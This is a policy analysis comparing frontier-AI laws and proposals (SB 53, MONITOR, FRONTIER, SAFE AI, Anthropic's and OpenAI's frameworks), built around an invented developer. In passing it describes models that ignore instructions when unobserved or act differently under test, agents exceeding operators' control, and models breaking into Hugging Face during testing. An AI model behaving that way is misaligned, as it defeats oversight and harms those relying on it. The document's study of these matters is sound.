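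The group goes slightly too far when it suggests that a company could openly say it does almost nothing about these risks. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the attorney general could argue that a document without any protocols does not qualify, though one with very weak protocols probably would. The group presented the original RAISE Act as a better model because it required reasonable protections and banned unreasonably risky releases, but New York removed both provisions four months later.

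The text of SB 53 supports the critics on verification. Singer and colleagues say the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims, but that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. For now the state depends largely on published documents, confidential summaries and whistleblowers. The approach comes from an expert report that Newsom commissioned, which warned that transparency alone was insufficient.

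The way the laws assign liability gives developers an incentive to be vague. Ellerby's promise of a filter at 40 tasks gives the attorney general a specific commitment to enforce. A competitor that promises "safeguards appropriate to the risk" could release the same model without a filter and argue that it had kept its word. Vagueness therefore lowers the risk of a fine, though customers, employees and journalists may still prefer the company with the clearer promise.

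The EU Code, by contrast, requires signatories to write measurable tiers. A company could publish the same tiers in California, where the state could enforce them. Or it could keep them in the confidential framework it sends to the AI Office and publish a vaguer document for the American states. SB 53 does not require the two documents to match, although the company could not make misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

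New York has the best chance of limiting vague promises, because its law requires detailed frameworks and lets the new office write rules to implement the law. The office could probably require each framework to state a measurable threshold and what the company will do when a model reaches it. The office would have much less basis for setting that threshold, because the legislature removed the ban on unreasonable risk that could have justified one.

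## Rules that forbid release without prior approval

Under a prior-approval rule, a developer may not release a model until a regulator has accepted the model's safety case. The model stays off the market if the case is weak or the review is unfinished. Britain applies this rule to offshore platforms and nuclear plants. No statute in Britain, the EU or the United States applies it to frontier AI, but a bill introduced in the US Senate in December 2026 would. China already requires companies to complete a security assessment before they open a chatbot to the public.

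### The argument for affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for such a rule. It proposes that regulators list the risks that matter and set a limit for each. A developer would then have to show that the way it builds and releases its models keeps every risk below its limit. Under the EU Code, by contrast, the fictional company Ellerby chose its own limit of 70 virus tasks and judged its own model against it.

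Developers in other dangerous industries already bear the burden of proof. Wasil and colleagues cite nuclear power in the United States, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They also give a reason for this burden that applies especially to AI. When engineers do not understand how a system works, that is itself a source of risk, and a record without disasters is weak evidence about rare, very large events. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster seals had eroded on earlier flights without causing an accident. Feynman saw the erosion as a warning that nobody fully understood the seals, and he did not think the earlier safe landings guaranteed that the next flight would be safe.

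The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Under affirmative safety, doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy would have counted against OpenAI rather than against California.

### Limits set by the regulator

Wasil and colleagues give illustrative probability limits for eight risks. The strictest is 1 in 100,000, for AI-enabled biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other major threats to national security. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for misinformation and for discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for economic shocks and extreme concentrations of power. Clymer, a coauthor, also led the earlier paper on safety cases, which used 1 in 1,000 as its example limit for a catastrophe, a hundred times higher than the strictest limit here.

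The limits don't specify a period, so their meaning is unclear. Suppose the limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each release, and ten companies each release four models a year, each just meeting that limit. The combined chance of a biological catastrophe from a year's releases is then about 1 in 2,500. If 1 in 100,000 is instead the yearly limit for the whole industry, each of the 40 releases may add only 1 in 4 million.

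A developer would also have to turn its test results into a probability. Suppose Ellerby estimates that 20 people a year will seriously try to use its chatbot for a biological attack. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, and anyone who does has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying out a major attack. The yearly risk is about

20 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/5,000,

which is 20 times a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000. Ellerby could get down to the limit by improving its safeguards until only 1 attacker in 20,000 gets past them. It could also get there by cutting its estimate of the number of attackers from 20 to one, and no test of the model would show whether that was justified. A regulator would therefore need people who can challenge the estimates, as nuclear inspectors challenge the failure rates of pumps and valves.

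### The evidence a developer would need

Wasil and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that a regulator could demand. The most familiar is evidence from a model's behaviour, such as red-teaming results, which is more convincing when the tests are more numerous and varied. They also suggest "sandwiching" experiments, in which a novice trains a model on a task by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or only how to produce answers that look right to the novice. Regulators need to know this because people without the expert's knowledge will rely on the answers.

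A model might act differently when it detects a test, so a regulator could ask for evidence about what happens inside the model as well as how it behaves. In one proposed exam, testers prepare perhaps 100 models that give the same answers in a set of situations. An unknown number of them have learned to ignore their instructions when they seem to be unobserved, and the developer has to identify these deceptive models by examining their internal workings. Another exam tests whether the developer can predict what its model will do in new situations.

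The most ambitious evidence would come from how a developer builds a system. Wasil and colleagues hope for designs with mathematical proofs that the system stays within certain bounds, and think governments might have to require such designs for systems above some level of capability.

Approval would also depend on the company's conduct. Ellerby might have to show that its model weights are hard to steal. Independent assessors could score its safety culture after interviewing staff and watching them work, as teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear plants. Ellerby would also need an emergency plan that includes alerting government officials, and perhaps a way for those officials to halt a dangerous experiment quickly.

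Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that, as of 2024, research into models' internal workings had not produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for frontier systems were rare. A regulator that required either kind of evidence at that time would have approved no frontier model. Accepting behavioural tests and good management instead would have allowed it to approve some, but with little protection against a model that behaves well only in tests. The same law can therefore act as a licensing system or a moratorium, depending on the evidence required, so a legislature that wants one and not the other should say which evidence is enough.

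In its Risk Management Framework, the American standards agency NIST already advises companies to stop developing and deploying a system when catastrophic risks are present. But NIST does not set an acceptable level of risk, and companies are free to ignore the framework. Wasil and colleagues want a regulator to review the evidence and decide whether a company has the risks under control.

### The MONITOR Act

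Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. In his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, he calls it commonsense oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the evaluations regime, relying on independent verification organisations to assess models instead of having the government test them directly. The bill leaves stronger state laws in force.

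MONITOR therefore puts the acceptance decision before release and outside the company, which neither the EU Code nor any of the state laws does. Hashim and colleagues do not report its test for approval, a deadline for the regulator or a right of appeal, and these details could change what the bill does:

- **The test.** If a model passes whenever its developer has followed its own framework, approval adds an outside check to SB 53 but leaves the standard with the company. If the regulator sets a limit on risk, the bill comes close to affirmative safety.
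- **The deadline.** A deadline protects companies from endless reviews, but the law must also settle what happens when the regulator misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory pre-release testing by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under that proposal CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it did not finish in time. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.
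- **The appeal.** An offshore operator can appeal to a minister, but the refusal stands in the meantime. If a court could suspend a refusal while it heard the case, an AI developer might release the model and replace it with a newer one before the judgment.

Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In July, Hess reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) that the government had nearly finished a voluntary framework for evaluating models before release. It was unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they would really be voluntary. A company that needs the government's goodwill may feel it has to wait for clearance, yet it has no published test to meet and no formal refusal to challenge. A statute could provide both, and could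 also stop officials from clearing a favoured company's models without proper review.

Congress has considered similar ideas. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models before the political mood turned against regulation and policymakers began to converge on published safety frameworks. In 2024 a group of senators introduced a bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* in the Commerce Department, but it did not pass. The following year Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release, with testing compulsory for developers above a computing threshold (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Compulsory testing amounts to prior approval only if someone can refuse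 the model afterwards.

Pressure on Congress grew after several AI agents acted outside their operators' control in the summer of 2026. By mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal were asking congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The next day a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the Senate. The coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before deployment (ARI, 2026). It did not ask for licences, so a law that let companies release audited models without permission could satisfy its requests.

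Schiff wrote that month, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that one of the most promising suggestions was to place truly independent monitors inside AI companies. He compared AI to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. Monitors who can only report what they see would leave the release decision with the company. MONITOR goes further by requiring approval from someone outside the company.

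### The British committee's ten gaps

The UK has a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but no law on frontier AI safety. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, praises AISI's work but points out that it is not a regulator and that companies cooperate with it voluntarily. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anything will happen if it disagrees with the developer about the model's safety.

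The committee names ten gaps in the British framework. Several are parts of a prior-approval regime:

| What Britain lacks, according to the committee | What the missing part would do |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Set the acceptance criterion |
| Statutory powers for access to models | Let officials test a model even if its developer objects |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Check the developer's evidence |
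| Evidence of safety before release | Make the developer write a case |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Give a refusal legal force |

It also calls for controls on training and internal use, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. It argues that the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, so companies would no longer set that criterion.

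These parts fall slightly short of requiring prior approval. A developer might have to submit evidence before release without having to wait for anyone to accept it. The government could then halt deployment, but only if it had read the evidence in time. The committee's summary does not specify whether a developer must wait, how long a review may take or how a company could appeal. It presents no single approach as sufficient. Alongside targeted rules, the MPs suggest a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

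Committee reports have no legal force, but the government is expected to respond to them within two months, which makes this response due by mid-January 2027. Before the report appeared, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 7 September about incidents in which agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had gone beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He then wrote to the committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

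The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went a little further on 30 November, when Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, questioned him in Parliament. In the transcript, which Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham calls for "a new conversation about AI". He reads from a letter, sent to him the day before, in which AISI warns that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. Byrne thinks Burnham took up many of the committee's principles. Britain would still need legislation to give anyone the power to stop a release.

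Legislation that let AISI block a model's release could make its testing harder, because companies currently give its testers access voluntarily and might share less with a body that had this power. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. A legal right of access would reduce the problem, and Parliament could also leave the testing to AISI and give the decision to a separate regulator. Offshore inspectors face the same tension to a lesser degree, because a platform's operator must let them on board.

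### China's assessment before launch

China has required companies to assess and register public chatbots since August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The duty covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most general chatbots. The Measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they exclude purely internal use.

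The company first assesses its own service or hires someone to do so. It sends the report to its provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with documents such as its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials also try out the service before the national regulator completes the registration. The procedure is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because in practice companies wait for it to be completed before launch. The Measures do not create a special right of appeal.

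A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has given companies detailed pass marks since November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard and builds on a technical document that regulators had used since early 2024. The main marks are these:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
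| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A chatbot that refuses everything would pass the third test but fail the fourth. Western developers face the same trade-off between safety and usefulness, but no Western law sets a numerical threshold for either.

The standard mainly concerns content. Its list of 31 risks includes threats to state power and "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial confidentiality and violations of privacy. A model could refuse political questions perfectly and still complete 62 of Ellerby's 100 virus tasks. The pass marks are also unsuitable for rare disasters, since a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but not for instructions to make a pathogen.

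China's experience is therefore weak evidence that prior approval prevents catastrophes, but better evidence that a government can require it without closing the market. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, less than a year and a half after the rules took effect. However, checking answers against a list is much quicker than investigating whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so we can infer little from that number about how fast a safety case regime could move.

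### Expertise and delay

Critics of prior approval doubt that a regulator can judge these models. The people who understand them best mostly work for the developers, and a regulator that cannot understand a safety case may approve a bad one or block a good one. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, would instead have private verifiers examine the models. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. FAI, an American think tank, defends this approach, arguing that the industry's specialists have more capacity than the government and an incentive to compete.

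MONITOR would also use private verifiers, so it shares this advantage. But a regulator that must grant approval still needs enough expertise to recognise a poor report, such as QinetiQ's endorsement of the Nimrod safety case. The British committee likewise thinks the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills itself.

An understaffed regulator lets unexamined models through if a missed deadline permits release, but holds back safe models if developers must wait for approval. A rule that requires approval therefore gives companies a reason to support a larger budget for the regulator, although they may find it cheaper to lobby for a weaker law. In 1992, drug companies in the United States accepted a deal in which Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge them fees to hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions.

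Even a well-staffed regulator takes time to review a model, and people go without the model's benefits while they wait. Network defenders, for instance, may need the newest models to find weaknesses before attackers do. AI also changes quickly. In his September statement, Narayan cited AISI tests in which the length of cyber tasks that leading models can reliably finish doubled every five months, with the newest models improving even faster. The six months' notice that offshore operators give is longer than that doubling time.

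A regulator could shorten the wait by reading the safety case while the developer is still training the model, and by approving a limited release to vetted users first. Whether the remaining delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk the review removes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a review lowers its chance by 1 in 1,000. The review is then worth about $1 billion, which would justify a month's delay if the delay cost less than that. If the review lowers the chance by only 1 in a million, it is worth $1 million, and almost any delay to a major model would cost more. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for British MPs, that experts disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Much of the dispute over delay probably comes from this disagreement.

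The committee replies instead that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that a careful review could therefore speed up the benefits overall. That seems plausible for hospitals and banks, but more than a billion people already use AI without such a review, so distrust has evidently not prevented its spread.

### Large companies, foreign models and open weights

Requiring approval could also protect the companies that are already ahead. A safety case costs a start-up roughly as much as it costs OpenAI, which has far more revenue to pay for it, so OpenAI's early support for licensing made some people suspicious. Wasil and colleagues would limit the burden to highly capable systems that present risks to society as a whole, which would spare most start-ups but not the few that build frontier models. A legislature could exempt those few by revenue, as New York now does, but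 a model is equally dangerous whatever the size of the company that builds it. Public funding for testing would be better because it would reduce small companies' costs while holding them to the same standard.

A national rule may also fail to cover the leading models. The British committee observes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of them, beyond the reach of British law. Britain could still forbid those companies to sell an unapproved model to British customers, as the EU can restrict models on its own market. That would protect people in Britain from some kinds of domestic misuse, but not from an attacker who used the model abroad. An American licensing law would cover many more of the leading developers, which is one reason MONITOR matters more than any British bill is likely to.

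Open weights widen the gap. The committee warns that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, which are easy to adopt and hard to control after release. China's Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not control what people elsewhere do with downloaded weights. Critics conclude that prior approval would burden law-abiding developers while others release similar models freely.

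Where the law can reach a developer, the best argument for requiring approval before release is that nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model afterwards. The argument is weaker when a foreign model of equal ability is already available to download, since blocking a domestic one then removes little risk. A regulator could therefore assess how much risk a new model adds to that from models people can already obtain. But developers could then justify each release by comparing it with the last one, so the regulator would also need to limit the total risk.

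### Approving the company instead of the model

Some critics accept that the largest developers need special rules but think that laws should apply to companies, not models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, June 2025). They would choose which companies to regulate using a measure such as spending on AI research and development, instead of the computing power used to train a model. Training compute has become a poor guide to a model's capabilities, because developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers. Many dangers also come from a company's conduct, such as protecting its secrets badly or using an unreleased model in its own research.

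A rule that applies only at release misses dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any release that a licensing rule could have blocked. Rules that apply to companies rather than to each release could cover security, internal use and research management all year round, and the regulator would not have to repeat its review for every small update.

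A company-wide approach can fail because a careful company can still build a dangerous model. If Ellerby held a general licence, its next model might complete 90 virus tasks instead of 62, and the regulator could not tell from the quality of Ellerby's management whether the safeguards were strong enough. Britain's nuclear regulator deals with a similar problem by licensing the company and also requiring its consent for particular stages of work. An AI regulator could likewise license the developer, let it release minor updates freely, and require a new safety case when a model is materially more capable or when the developer wants to publish its weights. In Affirmative safety, Wasil and colleagues already propose examining a company's security, culture and emergency plans as well as its models.

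## Rules that let a release go ahead unless the government stops it

Several American proposals from 2026 would require developers to test their models and publish the results, but would let them release the models without anyone's permission. An inconclusive safety case would not keep a model off the market unless officials acted to stop the release, and in some versions they would have to prove the danger to a judge.

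Two of these proposals came from companies that the rules would bind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Members of Congress have since written others.

### OpenAI's deadline

OpenAI's "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI" (2 June 2026) proposes that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI has enough expertise and staff. CAISI would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. The developer would have to explain why its handling of any remaining risks was appropriate, which is close to writing a safety case.

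CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the model. The developer would make the acceptance decision itself, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for example because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Fatima Faisal Khan, who annotated the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks that disclosure and later liability would be workable for most of what it covers. Both would be weakest against catastrophes, which they cannot undo. She also objects that the deadline makes the rule least restrictive when CAISI is busiest. She suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. An extension would be a simple improvement, but the law should also pause the deadline while CAISI waits for information. Otherwise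 a developer could use up the time by answering slowly.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's proposal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an accompanying essay that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", as Quartz reported.

The framework covers developers that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold matches the EU's. The spending test would cover a well-funded company with few customers, which New York's amended law exempts from its main duties.

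Covered developers would test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At least every six months, they would publish a risk report explaining how harm could occur, what they do to prevent it and how much risk remains. Readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information. The report resembles a single safety case covering all of a developer's models. When a developer releases a materially more capable model, it would publish a system card explaining how the model changes that assessment. An independent evaluator would review the risk report and publish any disagreement with its main claims.

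Anthropic offers several options for blocking dangerous models. Under the main one, a government agency could seek a remedy for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

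The agency could seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. A developer that skipped its evaluation might therefore keep selling its current model while being banned from releasing its next one.

Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could require it to sue for every remedy, except that it could issue temporary orders for imminent risks, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. A serious drawback of this second restraint is that if government scientists with classified knowledge of weapons found a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both missed, the agency could not act on it unless it could also show one of the four violations.

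### The draft bill and the judge

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been offering to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause at least $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) lists the same three causes. The list omits automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework.

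An evaluator who found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal body could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

Anthropic says the bill represents the proposals in its framework, but by these accounts the bill is narrower. Under the June framework, a missing or rushed evaluation could by itself justify a ban on further releases, while under the October draft of the bill, the power to block a release depends on how much harm the model could do.

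The department would need convincing evidence about a disaster that has not happened. This is a more serious difficulty than the threshold, which TechSpot mocks for excluding a disaster with 49 deaths and $999 million in damage. That criticism is a little unfair, because California uses nearly the same threshold and other laws still apply to smaller disasters.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. As introduced, the bill requires a "large" developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor to check that it does. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* points out that only "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must have a licensed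 verifier judge whether their safety practices are good enough.

A verifier who concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what the Secretary could do next:

- A provisional order can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days. It needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
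- A final order needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.
- Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal court in Washington.

A company that disobeys can face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience is a crime.

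Anthropic's October draft has much in common with this procedure, including the 72-hour report, the Washington court and the exclusion of other federal bodies. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act has the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, while Anthropic's draft has a judge decide whether to stop it, so the model might remain on sale while the government makes its case.

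A dispute under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could depend on the meaning of "imminent". The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and it defines a catastrophic risk much as California does, as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm from a single incident. Taken literally, this wording requires the risk to be present or close, but not the disaster itself. The Secretary could argue that a model creates a present risk from the day of its release, even if an attacker would need a year to prepare. The developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. If a court agreed with the developer, the Secretary's power could become nearly useless against threats that take a long time to prepare, such as biological weapons.

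The single-incident rule leaves another gap. A model that carried out a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would do $2 billion in damage, but no single theft would reach the $1 billion threshold.

The verifier asks whether the developer has reduced risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier found that a model failed this test and recommended corrections, the Secretary still could not issue an emergency order unless the risk was also imminent.

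Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still lets the government block dangerous models and has no binding federal safety standards. It no longer overrides stronger state laws, whereas the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

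### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's summary. A discussion draft followed in early December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", with civil penalties for violations.

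The draft goes well beyond emergencies. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would therefore no longer decide what counts as safe enough. Hashim and colleagues attribute a requirement for formal approval of each model only to the MONITOR Act, so under the draft a release could apparently go ahead if the Secretary did not object.

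Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability would give a company a reason to hold back a model it has doubts about, even if the Secretary does not act. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep specified levels of human oversight.

Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, while the emergency power would start almost immediately. Until then, the government would have to rely mainly on stopping individual models. In the AISI tests, the length of cyber tasks that leading models can finish doubled every five months. At that rate, it would grow about twelvefold over the 18 months.

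### One inconclusive case under three rules

Suppose the developer Ellerby wants to release a model, Ellerby 4, and writes a safety case about the risk that it will help with cyberattacks. One red team got past the safeguards and another failed. An independent evaluator with full access estimates a 30% chance that the model's risk of causing a billion-dollar cyberattack is above 1 in 10,000 per year. More tests could settle the question but would take months.

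Assume that all three rules below use 1 in 10,000 as the limit, so that they differ only in who has to prove what.

**If release requires approval**, Ellerby must show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit. Its evidence supports only 70% confidence, so the regulator refuses and Ellerby 4 stays off the market.

Under a rule that allows release once a deadline passes, a government laboratory has 60 days to test the model. It reproduces the successful attack but does not finish its other tests. Ellerby releases the model on day 61. Even if the laboratory had finished and advised against release, Ellerby could have published the advice and gone ahead.

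**Court order on proof of imminent risk.** Under this rule, a judge decides whether to stop the release, as in Anthropic's draft, and the risk must be "imminent", as in the FRONTIER Act. The government must show that the risk is more likely than not above the limit. The evidence supports only a 30% probability that it is, so the judge refuses to stop the release.

Clearer evidence would reduce the disagreement:

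| Chance that the risk is above the limit | Approval needed | Deadline, then release | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Released | Released | Released |
| 30% | Blocked | Released | Released |
| 80% | Blocked | Released, perhaps with a published warning | Blocked |

The approval rule and the court rule give different answers whenever the chance is between 5% and 50%. Frontier models could easily fall in that range. For example, the results of the laboratory trial of novices were compatible with anything from a small drop in their success to more than a doubling.

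Lawmakers could narrow the range without shifting the burden of proof. If a judge could stop a release on a 20% chance that the risk was too high, the government would win the case against Ellerby 4. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order may work this way, since the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue a 45-day order. But an eight-week trial, like the one with novices, would still be running when the order expired.

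The three rules also give Ellerby different incentives to look for evidence. Under the approval rule, it has to run the missing tests before it can sell its model. Under the court rule, it has less reason to run them, because it can already sell the model and the results could help the government stop the sale. Compulsory evaluation reduces this disincentive, and Anthropic's June framework reduces it further by making it a violation to give evaluators too little time or access. Neither would catch Ellerby 4, because its evaluator had full access and still could not reach a conclusion.

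### Due process, speed and limits on state power

The events of June 2026 provide the best argument for making the government justify stopping a release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes an executive order that let developers volunteer models for a federal review of up to 30 days and expressly created no licensing requirement. Yet in the same month, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials who wanted to suspend a model because of imminent catastrophic risk would have to give their grounds in writing, tell the company how to get the suspension lifted, and defend it at a hearing if the company asked for one.

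Anthropic has particular reason to want such protections. Quartz reports that the government put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and would let a developer quickly challenge a remedy in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency order, but they could still act against a company on other grounds.

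Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor between a company and release is a legitimate aim. Speed is another reason to let releases go ahead by default. If most new models are safe enough, requiring approval delays all of them to catch a few unsafe ones, whereas an office that acts only against suspicious models can spend its time on those.

That advantage depends on officials learning about the danger early enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can publish its report on a new model on the day of release. A verifier could access a very large developer's records at any time, so the Secretary might hear of a problem sooner. A smaller developer would have only a compliance auditor, who would not have to judge whether the model is safe. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be much more likely to find a danger early, because they would test each model before anyone used it. Early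 warning matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights.

The government would also need staff who can prepare a case that would be upheld at a hearing. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the July bill establishes the responsible office in a single line of its definitions. The bill gives that office 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks, for licensing verifiers and for deciding when a modified model needs a new assessment. A developer with a large legal team could contest every order, and the Secretary would have to start again with a new finding every 90 days.

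### Rules drafted by the companies they bind

ARI argues that companies that stand to gain from weak oversight should not write their own rules. It says the three leading developers have each weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the last two years. All three have published plans for federal legislation. ARI accepts that their expertise should inform the rules, but wants the government to have the final say.

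OpenAI's proposal is easier to criticize because it leaves every release decision with the developer and excuses the developer from waiting when CAISI is late. OpenAI also wants CAISI to work out with developers how to measure AI's ability to improve itself, using data the developers supply. Khan worries more about this, because companies could then influence what counts as dangerous without any change to the statute. She would let them contribute, but have CAISI publish its methods, get independent checks and keep final authorship.

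Anthropic's proposals are harder to dismiss as self-serving. They would let a court stop Anthropic's own models, which California's law does not do, and the June framework would keep state laws in place unless Congress passed something at least as strong. Parts of ARI's conditions on state law match Anthropic's almost word for word, so a clause is not weak just because a company wrote it.

The restraints on the regulator deserve more suspicion, because courts can protect developers from arbitrary orders without a rule that forbids the regulator to use its own judgement of risk. Under that rule, the regulator would need the evaluator or Ellerby to agree that the danger was significant before it could act on its own tests of Ellerby 4, even if those tests raised its estimate of the chance of excessive risk from 30% to 80%.

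## How "acceptable risk" is turned into a test a model can fail

A model can fail a standard of "acceptable risk" only if someone has specified what to measure and where the limit lies. Companies and governments write these acceptance criteria in three main forms. Ellerby, the invented developer, could adopt any of them:

- A capability threshold limits what the model can do. The model fails if it completes 70 or more of Ellerby's 100 virus tasks.
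- A risk threshold limits how likely a harm is. The model fails if it adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people.
- A comparison limits how much risk the model adds to some baseline. The model fails if it helps attackers more than the models they can already get.

Each form can stop a release, but a company can also write each one so that no model ever fails.

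### Limits on what a model can do

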